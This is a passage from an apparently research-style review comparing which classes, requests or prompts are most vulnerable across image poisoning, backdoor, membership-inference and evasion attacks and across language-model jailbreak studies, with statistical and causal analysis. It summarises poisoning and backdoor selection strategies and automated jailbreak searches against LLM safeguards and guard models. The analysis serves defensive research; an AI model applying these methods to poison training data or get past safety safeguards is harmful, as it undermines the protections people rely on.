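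In the gradient-matching results, the success rate typically has a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points across images within a class, compared with roughly 10 points across class averages. This supports *MetaPoison*'s claim, although choosing images with extreme EPA probably inflates the within-class figure.

Variation between images also weakens *MetaPoison*'s class ranking, in which frogs were the easiest target and trucks the hardest. *MetaPoison* used the same five images of each class against all ten poison classes. If success rates have a standard deviation of 26 points between images, the average over five images has a standard error of about 12 points, and the difference between two classes has one of about 16. The ranking may reflect the choice of frog and truck photos as much as any general difference between the classes.

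#### Position within a group

*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* found large differences between subgroups in how much poison an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* explores one reason, using linear classifiers on artificial two-dimensional data. Subgroups at the edge of a cluster were easy to poison, because the boundary could move past them without misclassifying many other points. Subgroups in the middle were much harder, and one attack on such a subgroup needed more than 800 poisoning points. The boundary had to cut through their neighbours, and the clean training data for those neighbours counteracted the change.

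The article also reports attacks on census data, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The clean model correctly classified everyone in two groups of lower earners: people who had never married, and divorced craft and repair workers. Poisoning took 1,490 added points for the first group and 281 for the second. Clean accuracy can't explain this difference, though the model could have classified one group by a narrower margin. The result shows that equally accurate groups can differ in how hard they are to poison, but it comes from linear models on non-image data, so it may not hold for image classes such as cats and trucks.

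### A rough comparison of poisoning and PGD

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* publishes enough figures for a rough comparison of its classes with an evasion ranking, though it doesn't make one itself. For each true class, it gives the average success rates for the hardest and easiest of the nine labels the attacker could choose. The table ranks classes by the mean of those two rates and repeats the PGD ranking from Tian and colleagues. Rank 1 is the most vulnerable.

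| Class | Success with the hardest label (%) | Success with the easiest label (%) | Poisoning rank | PGD rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 92 | 99 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 91 | 98 | 2 | 3 |
| Deer | 86 | 99 | 3 | 2 |
| Frog | 83 | 98 | 4 | 5 |
| Truck | 80 | 95 | 5 | 9 |
| Automobile | 83 | 90 | 6 | 10 |
| Ship | 67 | 93 | 7 | 7 |
| Horse | 69 | 87 | 8 | 6 |
| Bird | 60 | 84 | 9 | 4 |
| Airplane | 57 | 74 | 10 | 8 |

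The squared rank differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 68/990 = 0.59. This is below the 0.65 needed for significance with ten classes. Using only the hardest label gives 0.56, and using only the easiest gives 0.62. Poisoning's correlation with the transfer-based attack is even lower, at 0.39.

Both rankings have cat, dog and deer as the three weakest classes. If they agreed on nothing else, the expected rho would be 0.64, slightly more than the observed 0.59. Among the remaining seven classes, rho is −0.18, so there is no sign of agreement in the rest of the ranking.

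The bird class accounts for much of the difference. It is one of the weakest classes under PGD, which left only 39% of birds correctly labelled, compared with 67% of trucks. Under poisoning, birds were harder to attack than trucks by about 16 points. This gap is roughly four standard errors, based on the published spread across images, so random variation between images is unlikely to explain the reversal.

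These experiments differ in more than the type of attack. The poisoned models were trained normally, while the PGD results come from an adversarially trained model. The poisoning experiment also used 100 images per class with very high or very low EPA instead of a random sample. The hardest and easiest labels may not represent the other seven. Running both attacks with the same architecture, training method and test images would remove these differences.

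The correlation of 0.59 is too uncertain to support either a common cause or separate ones. If we treat the ten classes as a sample, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

### Backdoors

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* excludes backdoor attacks on the grounds that their difficulty depends largely on the trigger rather than on the image under attack, but it doesn't test this claim. If the claim is right, changing the trigger could change which classes are most vulnerable, so there may be no stable ranking of classes to compare with the ranking for evasion attacks.

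*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests three triggers: a small patch (BadNets), a pattern blended into the whole image (Blended) and a wave pattern (SIG). In its version of the attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already have the target label, so no labels need changing.

The team compared choosing the training images at random with choosing unusual ones. To find unusual images, they used a network trained on other data to represent each image as a list of numbers, then measured its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class. They reasoned that these images are harder to learn from their normal content, so a model relies more on the trigger.

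The table shows success rates when 10% of the chosen class carried the trigger. "Unusual" refers to selection using a network trained on labelled images.

| Dataset and network | Selection | BadNets (%) | Blended (%) | SIG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Random | 45.0 | 37.6 | 60.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Unusual | 92.1 | 60.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Random | 78.4 | 23.8 | 45.5 |
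| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Unusual | 89.6 | 38.8 | 74.4 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | Random | 5.8 | 41.5 | 48.1 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet18 | Unusual | 8.5 | 47.9 | 56.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, selecting unusual images raised the success rate of BadNets by 47 points, while changing the trigger under random selection changed it by at most 23 points. With VGG19, the trigger changed the success rate by up to 55 points, compared with 11 to 29 for image selection. On the traffic signs, the trigger mattered far more than image selection. So the trigger is important, but the claim that it largely determines difficulty doesn't hold in general.

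These results don't fully test the claim, because the experiments vary which images carry the trigger during training, while the claim is about the images that the attacker later wants the model to misclassify. Nguyen and colleagues also average over all the triggered test images, which could hide a class that resists the trigger.

They also attack only one class per dataset, so their results can't be used to rank classes. A comparison would need to rank source classes by how often the trigger changes the predicted label of their test images, and target classes by how easily the attacker can produce their labels, using several triggers for each. If the source ranking changed completely with the trigger, it would be hard to argue that classes are vulnerable to these attacks and to evasion for the same reason.

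### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) looks for the training images that membership inference exposes most clearly. Its CIFAR-10 network, trained with two methods for reducing overfitting, reached 91.78% accuracy on test images, but an attacker could still identify some of the training images.

They selected training images that the attack identified at a threshold where it wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members. They then plotted the network's internal representations in two dimensions. The selected images lay mainly near the edges of their class clusters. Examples included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird against the sky and a horse with a rider. They suggest that the network memorised such details because the images lacked the usual features of their class.

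This finding resembles the result for poisoning, where groups at the edge of a cluster were also easier to attack. But the evidence is mostly visual, and reducing a high-dimensional space to two dimensions can distort distances. A stronger test would measure each image's distance from the centre of its class in the original space and correlate it with exposure.

Khalil and colleagues also don't report how many exposed images come from each class, so their results can't show whether cat, usually the class most vulnerable to evasion, is also the most exposed to membership inference. Every cluster has edges, so exposed images could be near the edges even if all ten classes were equally vulnerable.

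#### How test errors can create agreement

Ordinary test errors could make the class rankings agree. Suppose an attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. The attack's advantage is the share of members it identifies minus the share of non-members it wrongly flags:

advantage = training accuracy − test accuracy

For Khalil and colleagues' network, this is 99.85 − 91.78 = 8.1 percentage points. The best advantage they report for that network is 15.4 points, so this very simple attack would achieve just over half that. The gap also suggests that the network still overfits somewhat, even though it generalises well.

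Many networks label almost every training image correctly in every class. For such a network, the simple attack's advantage on a class nearly equals the class's test error. The clean networks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* labelled 82.66% of test cats correctly, so if one of them labelled all its training cats correctly, the attack would have an advantage of about 17 points on cats. For a class with 95% test accuracy, the advantage would be 5 points.

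Robust accuracy includes the same test errors, so those errors alone could produce similar class rankings for the two attacks. To check for this, researchers could use survival shares for evasion and compare members with non-members only among correctly labelled images.

#### Comparing the same images

Comparing individual images is harder than comparing classes, because membership inference exposes images in the training set, while researchers normally measure robust accuracy on images outside it. Measuring robust accuracy on training images instead could overstate it, since a model may resist evasion better on images it has trained on.

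One solution is to train many models on random halves of the data, so that each image is a member for some models and a non-member for others. Researchers can then measure an image's exposure by comparing the two groups of models, and its vulnerability to evasion by using only the models that didn't train on it. This takes more computation, but it gives both scores for every image, so researchers can compare them within each class as well as between classes.

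Repeating the comparison on several datasets would also help. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that vulnerability to membership inference depends on the data as well as the type of model. A matching order on CIFAR-10 could therefore reflect a peculiarity of that dataset.

### Similar predictors are not matching rankings

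Difficult or unusual images play a different role in each of these attacks. In targeted poisoning, a difficult test image is often an easier target. In a backdoor attack, the attacker benefits from adding the trigger to unusual training images, but the targets are other images. In membership inference, the attacker discovers that an unusual image was in the training set. A class with many unusual images might therefore be useful for planting a backdoor without being especially vulnerable to one.

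*SoK*, the survey by Duddu and colleagues, connects long-tailed training data with evasion, membership inference, and attacks that infer sensitive attributes or properties of the training set. It also suggests that an attacker could poison the data to lengthen the tail and make some of these attacks more effective.

Two attacks can share a fairly strong predictor and still not agree on which classes are vulnerable. For example, if classes' vulnerability to evasion and their vulnerability to membership inference each had a correlation of 0.70 with how unusual their images are, the formula used for CW and JSMA shows that the correlation between the two vulnerabilities could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. A value near the middle of that range would be more typical, but only a direct comparison can determine it.

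None of the studies discussed here correlates class rankings under evasion with rankings under poisoning, backdoors or membership inference on the same model. The table lists the comparisons their results allow.

| Attacks | Ranked unit | Result | Missing controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and five other evasion attacks, Raina and Gales | Images | Rho of 0.82 to 0.95 | Class difficulty; separate correlations within and between classes |
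| Five evasion attacks, Tian and colleagues | Classes | Rho of 0.87 to 1.00 on one model | Repeated training runs; an independent measure of class difficulty |
| Small pixel changes and patches or rotations | None | No ranking to compare | A class ranking for patches and rotations |
| PGD and gradient matching, calculated from separate studies | Classes | Rho of 0.59, not significant | Same model and training method; random images; class difficulty |
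| Gradient matching and *MetaPoison* | Classes | Frog and truck are fourth and fifth under gradient matching, but easiest and hardest under *MetaPoison* | Same training data; more than five target images per class in *MetaPoison* |
| Evasion and backdoors | None | Nguyen and colleagues attack one class per dataset | Success by source and target class; several triggers |
| Evasion and membership inference | None | Khalil and colleagues find exposed images near the edges of classes | Exposure by class; clean errors; class difficulty |

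## Comparing vulnerability rankings in language models

Most of the image comparisons ranked only ten classes and had few repeated runs. Some recent jailbreak studies rank hundreds or thousands of items and repeat the attacks or the training, which gives a better idea of how much agreement to expect. However, most of these studies compare safeguards or models rather than attacks.

### What takes the place of a class

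A jailbreak succeeds if the model complies with a harmful request. Researchers can rank individual requests or categories of requests, such as fraud or hate. They can also rank individual prompts, since the same request can appear in many jailbreak prompts.

How researchers divide harmful requests into categories can change the category ranking, even if the model's responses stay the same. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sorted requests into five categories, using existing benchmark labels where possible and keywords elsewhere. One of the benchmarks had no separate category for fraud. With only five categories, correlations between rankings are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

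Related categories aren't independent evidence either. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested 82 models on 11 harmful categories and measured how differently each pair of models responded in each category. Categories with similar prompts produced similar patterns of differences between models, with a correlation of 0.649. The 11 categories may therefore provide less information than 11 unrelated ones would, just as the cat and dog classes in CIFAR-10 may provide less than two unrelated classes.

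Helm and colleagues could also predict a model's vulnerability in one category from its responses in another. Responses to harmless prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as responses in a typical harmful category, which suggests that models differ in their general tendency to comply. This helps explain why some models are more vulnerable than others, but not why one category is more vulnerable than another, since a general tendency could raise or lower vulnerability in every category together.

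### Repeating the same attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether different safeguards around a language model fail on the same harmful requests. Their seven safeguards included a filter for unlikely text, two probes that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, a separate network that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They tested 100 requests on Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. An automated search attacked each safeguard separately and adapted its prompts to that safeguard. They ran every search three times.

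Each run produces a list of 100 successes and failures. The correlation between two such lists is called phi:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of requests on which each attack succeeded, and p₁₂ is the share on which both did.

For the fifteen pairs of safeguards without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. With 100 requests, a value above about 0.20 is significantly different from zero, so these values look like strong evidence of a shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the reason to be that all the safeguards protect the same network, which was plausible.

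But zero was the wrong baseline, because runs of the search were correlated even with no safeguard. The three pairs of undefended runs had φ correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. The search succeeded on about 74% of requests against the undefended model. At that rate, a φ of 0.62 means that out of 100 requests, two runs both succeed on about 67, both fail on about 19 and disagree on the other 14 or 15. Two unrelated runs would both succeed on only about 55.

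Five of the fifteen pairs were above this baseline, but by at most 0.026. The baseline's three estimates had a much larger spread (0.094), and the 95% interval for a typical pair was 0.343 wide, so no pair measurably exceeded the agreement between repeated attacks on the bare model.

The safeguards still don't fail independently. Because the search is random, we should expect φ to reach only about 0.62 even if two safeguards exposed exactly the same requests. Both the baseline and the pairs came close to that limit, so the safeguards in each pair probably expose mostly the same requests. But the bare model exposes them too, so the overlap isn't evidence of a weakness in the safeguards.

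Five of these six safeguards also did very little against this attack, leaving the success rate between 72% and 75%. Four of those five blocked none of the 100 prompts that the search produced against them. Comparing two such safeguards is therefore almost the same as comparing two runs of the undefended attack.

The guard model cut the attack success rate to 3%, and its correlations with the other safeguards were between 0.014 and 0.110. Too few attacks still succeeded to tell from these low correlations whether it has different weaknesses.

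An automated grader labelled each response as harmful or not, but its errors explain little of the randomness. When it graded identical responses twice, the two sets of labels had an average φ of 0.926. One of the researchers labelled the responses that were difficult to grade automatically, along with a sample of the rest. With those labels, the baseline fell to 0.594, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

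### How much request difficulty explains

Some requests are harder to get past the model than others, whatever safeguard surrounds it. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this difficulty by how often each request succeeded against the undefended model. Controlling for it lowered the average φ among the fifteen pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% reduction. Because each request had only three undefended runs, the measure has four possible values, so difficulty could also explain part of the remaining association.

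They also fitted a model in which safeguards share nothing except the difficulty of the requests:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + u

P is the probability that the attack succeeds, α depends only on the safeguard, and u depends only on the request. The standard deviation of u was 2.73, so a request one standard deviation easier than average has about 15 times the odds of success. This model predicts an average φ of 0.487 for the fifteen pairs, which is 83% of the observed value.

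Controlling for difficulty can remove a real common cause, as it can with images. This is less of a concern here because the claim being tested is that the safeguards share a weakness, and the difficulty scores come from attacks run with no safeguards in place.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a second attack, in which another language model writes the prompts, and with Llama-2, which refuses much more often. The table compares the results. "Largest excess" is the largest amount by which any pair exceeded the baseline.

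| Model and attack | Success without safeguards | Baseline φ, three pairs of runs | Largest excess | Association removed by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, automated search | 74% | 0.658, 0.637, 0.564 | 0.026 | 71% |
| Vicuna, model-written prompts | 22% | 0.402, 0.309, 0.178 | 0.030 | 48% |
| Llama-2, automated search | 15% | 0.504, 0.237, 0.171 | 0.211 | 34% |

The Llama-2 results show why one repeat isn't enough. After two runs, the baseline was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run lowered the average baseline to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. There were too few successes for the comparison to settle the question.

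#### Two attacks on the same requests

The two attacks on Vicuna come closest to the comparison we want because they target the same model with the same requests. Without safeguards, the automated search succeeded on 222 of 300 attempts and the model-written prompts on 67. They had 61 successes in common, which gives a φ of only 0.21.

This agreement is less weak than it sounds, because the success rates are so different that φ couldn't have exceeded 0.32. The search succeeded on 91% of the attempts on which the model-written prompts succeeded, compared with 74% of all attempts. Requests vulnerable to the weaker attack were therefore usually vulnerable to the stronger one too, possibly because some requests are easier to attack with either method. The search may have succeeded more often partly because it tried more candidate prompts, a median of 720 per request compared with 24 for the other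 attack.

With the guard model, the search succeeded nine times and the model-written prompts succeeded 58 times, despite having fewer candidates. Only three successes were shared, and about two would be expected by chance. Nine successes are too few to compare the rankings reliably, but the result suggests that agreement on an undefended model may not persist once an effective safeguard is added.

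### Separate training runs on the same data

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained in the same way have the same weaknesses, which a baseline from repeated attacks on one model can't show. They used 25 data recipes, meaning collections of training text with particular rules for filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds, then safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders, for a total of 150 models.

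They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. They measured a model's vulnerability to a prompt as the share of its coherent responses that weren't refusals. They then correlated vulnerability across prompts for each pair of models and corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
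|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data lowers it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

Even the lowest average, 0.779, is high. All the models had the same architecture, safety training and test prompts, and some prompts are simply more effective than others. To see how much agreement comes from the prompts, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. A template is reusable jailbreak text that can surround many different requests. For each model, they estimated:

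vulnerability = average + template effect + request effect + remainder

Suppose a model's average vulnerability is 50%, a template raises it by 30 points, and a request lowers it by 10. The expected vulnerability for the combination is 70%. If the model complies 90% of the time, the remaining 20 points are specific to that combination.

After the team removed the template and request effects, the average correlation fell to 0.421 for separate runs on the same data and to 0.365 across data recipes, but it was still about 0.95 for models from the same pretraining run. On these prompts, the gap between models that share a run and models that share only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Largely the same templates and requests are effective across separately trained models, but the effects of particular combinations of the two depend much more on the individual run.

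#### What one model can say about its data

These results are good evidence against attributing one model's most vulnerable prompts to its pretraining data. A second model trained on the same data would rank the prompts noticeably differently, and a model trained on different data would agree with the first model almost as well as the second does.

The ranking of attacks changes too. In 67% of pairs of models from the same run, the same template worked best on both models, compared with only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so part of the disagreement is noise. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points, their order reversed on a separate run about a quarter of the time.

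Models pretrained from the same seed can still differ almost as much as models pretrained from different seeds. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844 with the original and with each other, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on that data recipe and 0.985 for models from a single run. Small differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations are enough to make long training runs from the same seed produce different models.

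The averages may understate the effect of the data, because several recipes are filtered versions of the same source. One unusual recipe kept only the top 3% of documents according to a quality classifier. Models trained on it in separate runs had an average correlation of 0.794 with each other and 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, changing the data mattered nearly as much as changing the run.

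The automated judge is another weakness, since it put the average vulnerability at about 53% and an audit lowered the estimate to about 28%. Models from the same run often give nearly identical responses, so a repeated judging error could make them seem more alike than they are. The researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Under these labels, sharing a run still raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156, compared with 0.203 under the judge's labels. The interval for the human result was wide, from 0.036 to 0.294, but excluded zero.

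All the models are also far smaller than today's leading systems. The gap was similar at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but that is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

The study compares different models under the same prompts, but it doesn't test whether two attacks rank the requests alike on one model. Comparing templates could test this, but the 1,212 prompts cover only about 4% of the 27,300 possible template-request combinations. A fuller set would let researchers rank the same requests under each template.

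### Categories before and under attack

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on eleven categories of hazard, with 24 harmful requests in each category. They sent each request in plain form and then used eleven jailbreak attacks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, with ranks in brackets, where 1 is the most vulnerable category.

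| Category | Plain requests | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 14.06 (4.5) | 22.66 (1) | +8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 (2.5) | 21.79 (2) | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 (2.5) | 20.60 (3) | +2.89 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 (7) | 20.45 (4) | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 (6) | 19.74 (5) | +8.29 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 (10) | 17.85 (6) | +14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 (1) | 17.67 (7) | −2.64 |
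| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 (8) | 16.87 (8) | +9.58 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56 (11) | 16.67 (9) | +15.11 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 (4.5) | 16.05 (10) | +1.99 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 (9) | 14.78 (11) | +9.57 |

The attacks reduced the range across categories from 18.8 points to 7.9 and changed the order of the categories. Sexual content was the most vulnerable category for plain requests but seventh under attack. Intellectual property was the most vulnerable under attack, and violent crimes had the largest increase.

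The two rankings have a rho of 0.48, below the 0.62 needed for significance with eleven categories. Most of this agreement arises because five categories (hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content) tend to rank high in both columns. Rho is −0.36 within these five categories and 0.03 within the other six. The split between animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 has a similar effect, but here the benchmark's scoring rules may be partly responsible. In the five categories, the rules treat the text itself as the harm, so a response can be unsafe without giving instructions for a harmful act.

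#### Why the range became narrower

The change in range could partly depend on the scale used to measure it. Pal compared plain and jailbreak prompts on twelve models and found increases of 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, log(P / (1 − P)), the increases were much more similar, ranging from 1.7 to 2.9. Most of the variation in percentage points came from the models' different starting points.

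That explanation doesn't work for the hazard categories. Their log-odds changes range from about −0.2 for sexual content to 2.5 for violent crimes, so attacks affected the categories very differently on that scale too.

Judging errors may have contributed. If a judge correctly flags a share s of unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then:

measured unsafe rate = f + (s − f) × true unsafe rate

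If s and f are the same for every category, the judge's errors multiply the differences between categories by s − f. On a set of human-labelled responses, the benchmark's judge had s = 0.836 and f = 0.379, which would reduce every difference by more than half. But these error rates can't apply to the benchmark results, because with an f of 0.379 the judge would label at least 37.9% of responses in every category unsafe, and no category exceeded 23%. The judge's errors must therefore vary between sets of responses, and they may vary between plain requests and attacks. Maple and colleagues note that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge, so some of the narrowing could come from the judge.

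The ranking for plain requests is imprecise too. Each category was tested with 24 requests on eight models, giving 192 responses, and only three of the responses for violent crimes were unsafe. The team also chose short, direct requests that were easy to turn into jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to other requests in the same category.

The table averages over all the attacks, so it can't show whether the same categories are most vulnerable to each one. The attacks varied a lot in strength, with role-play and template attacks producing unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several other kinds. Publishing the results by category for each kind of attack would allow a direct comparison of rankings without revealing any prompts.

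### What image studies could borrow

When several defended image classifiers agree on which classes are weakest, it would be useful to attack normally trained models as a baseline, using a perturbation budget small enough that they still classify some images correctly. If these models rank the classes in the same order as the defended ones, a shared weakness in the defences isn't needed to explain the agreement.

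Image researchers could also copy the nested training runs. They could train several models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and several on STL-10, then fine-tune each model twice. Comparing the vulnerability rankings of the classes shared by both datasets would show how much the rankings depend on the fine-tuning, the original run and the dataset.

A close equivalent to removing template and request effects is possible for targeted attacks on images. A researcher could estimate how easily attacks move images out of each source class and into each target class, remove these effects, and compare what remains across attacks. If two attacks both turned cats into dogs more often than these effects predict, that would be more specific evidence of a shared weakness than if both ranked cats as the most vulnerable class.

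The analogy with images has limits. A lookalike class can explain why an evasion attack succeeds on an image, but a jailbreak changes only the model's willingness to answer. A request for help with fraud is still about fraud afterwards, so a category's closest neighbours don't explain the attack's success in the same way.

Someone also has to judge whether a response is harmful, often under rules that differ between categories, whereas an image has a known correct label. Developers choose which requests a model should refuse, so a category can seem vulnerable because the developer's policy is more permissive than the benchmark's.

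Finally, language-model attacks have no widely accepted equivalent of the perturbation budget. A limit of 8/255 applies the same scale to every CIFAR-10 image, but the changes two jailbreaks make to a request may not be measurable on a common scale. The number of attempts measures effort rather than the size of the change, and it didn't predict which attack would do better against the guard model.

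## Testing whether agreement reflects a common cause

Even if two unlike attacks rank the classes similarly, and the agreement holds after every check for noise, clean errors and class groups, we still wouldn't know what the attacks have in common. Philosophers and psychologists worked on this problem long before adversarial attacks existed, and their arguments apply to attacks with little change.

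### What a correlation implies

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), it applies when two events A and B happen together more often than chance predicts, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Then A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case, C must meet four conditions:

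- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The first two conditions mean that once we know whether C happened, knowing about A no longer helps predict B. Reichenbach called this "screening off".

For example, suppose 20 of 100 classes have a lookalike. Of these, 80% are vulnerable to evasion and 80% to poisoning, compared with 10% of the other classes, and the two vulnerabilities are independent within each group. Overall, 24% of classes are vulnerable to each attack. If the vulnerabilities were unrelated, about 5.8% of classes would be vulnerable to both, but 13.6% are. Having a lookalike accounts for all of the excess. But about 6% of the classes vulnerable to both attacks have no lookalike, so finding the cause of the correlation doesn't prove that it explains why a particular class, such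 as cat, is vulnerable to both.

The principle implies only that some common cause exists, which could be class difficulty just as well as a specifically adversarial weakness. There may also be several common causes, in which case controlling for one leaves the correlation due to the others. So a partial correlation that stays above zero doesn't rule out the variable we controlled for as a common cause.

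Screening off doesn't identify a common cause either. Let X be a class's vulnerability to evasion, Z its vulnerability to poisoning and Y some third property, such as how often the model confuses the class with others. Three causal structures all predict that X and Z are correlated and that Y screens them off:

- X → Y → Z
- X ← Y ← Z
- X ← Y → Z

Y is a common cause only in the last of these three structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against assuming that anything that meets Reichenbach's conditions is a common cause. But an experimenter who can change Y directly can tell the structures apart, because changing Y affects only Z in the first, only X in the second, and both in the last.

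Some correlations have no common cause of the relevant sort. For example, robust errors under PGD and FGSM overlap because both include the same clean errors. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives another example: sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are correlated across years because both have risen for centuries, but consecutive years aren't independent samples. The ten classes of CIFAR-10, six of which are animals, aren't independent samples either.

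### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists faced the same problem when they found that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, inferred that a single general ability contributed to performance on all the tests. Inferring one underlying weakness from correlated attack results has the same form.

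For attacks, the one-factor model is

v_i(k) = a_i × g(k) + e_i(k)

Here v_i(k) is the vulnerability of class k to attack i, g(k) is the general weakness of the class, and a_i is the attack's loading, which measures how strongly v_i depends on g. The last term, e_i(k), is specific to the attack and independent of everything else. If v and g each have a standard deviation of 1 across classes, the correlation between attacks i and j is a_i × a_j.

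Four attacks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore have these correlations:

| | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Attack 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Attack 3 | | | 0.42 |

The four attacks form two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the correlations of the two pairs always gives the same result:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
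- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

Each product contains all four loadings once, so the products must be equal. Spearman used this equality to test for a general factor (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*). He calculated the differences between such products throughout a table of correlations and checked whether they were close to zero.

With enough classes, the test can detect a second common cause. If attacks 1 and 2 also share a search method that raises their correlation to 0.85, the first product becomes 0.357 while the others stay at 0.302. Ten classes are far too few to detect this difference of 0.055, because its standard error would be roughly 0.2. It would need nearly 400 classes to reach significance.

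The rank correlations between Tian and colleagues' attacks show a much larger difference. Multiplying the correlation between FGSM and the transfer-based attack by the correlation between PGD and the query-based attack gives 0.98. The other two pairings both give 0.77. One factor alone doesn't produce this pattern, which fits the earlier suggestion that the attacks also differ in strength. The attacks could still share a common cause in addition to whatever separates the stronger ones from the weaker ones.

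### Thomson's many small weaknesses

Even if the three products had been equal, that would not have shown that one mechanism was responsible. According to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw this problem as early as 1914. He proposed an alternative with no general factor, in which each test drew on a random selection of many small elements of the mind that he called bonds.

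For attacks, the bonds correspond to N separate weaknesses. Each varies independently from class to class, and all have the same variance. Attack 1 exploits a random fraction p₁ of them, and attack 2 exploits a random fraction p₂. A class's vulnerability to an attack is the sum of its weaknesses that the attack exploits.

Attack 1 exploits p₁N weaknesses, attack 2 exploits p₂N, and on average they have p₁p₂N in common. The covariance of the two sums is proportional to the number in common, and each variance is proportional to the number that the attack exploits. The expected correlation is therefore

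r₁₂ = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 weaknesses and fractions of 0.81 and 0.64, attacks 1 and 2 exploit 810 and 640 weaknesses and share about 518. Their correlation is 518/720 = 0.72, the same as in the one-factor example. Fractions of 0.49 and 0.36 for attacks 3 and 4 reproduce the rest of the table. The model's correlations also satisfy Spearman's test, because √(p₁p₂) × √(p₃p₄) = √(p₁p₃) × √(p₂p₄).

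So a perfect fit to the one-factor model doesn't establish a single mechanism. *Measuring mental capacity* reaches the same conclusion about intelligence, arguing that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about how the brain works.

Thomson claimed that the laws of chance alone could produce the pattern, but the derivation also assumes that every bond can contribute to every test. Tredoux objects that such bonds are just general ability cut into pieces. The attack version gives this objection some support, because the total of all N weaknesses correlates at √p₁ = 0.9 with vulnerability to attack 1, and 0.9 is also exactly attack 1's loading on g.

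Still, the distinction matters for fixing the problem. In the one-factor model, lowering g for cats by one standard deviation would lower their vulnerability to the four attacks by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. In Thomson's model, removing ten of 1,000 weaknesses would barely reduce vulnerability to any of the attacks.

Thomson's assumption is also easier to defend for similar attacks than for different ones. PGD and FGSM could plausibly exploit the same pool of weaknesses, but some weaknesses may be useful only to an attacker who can alter the training data. If evasion and membership inference exploited entirely separate pools of weaknesses, Thomson's model would predict no correlation between them.

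### Candidate causes

We can't distinguish between these models using correlations, so we need specific candidate causes whose effects an experiment could test. The table lists four, each with a pattern we would expect it to produce and a change that would test it.

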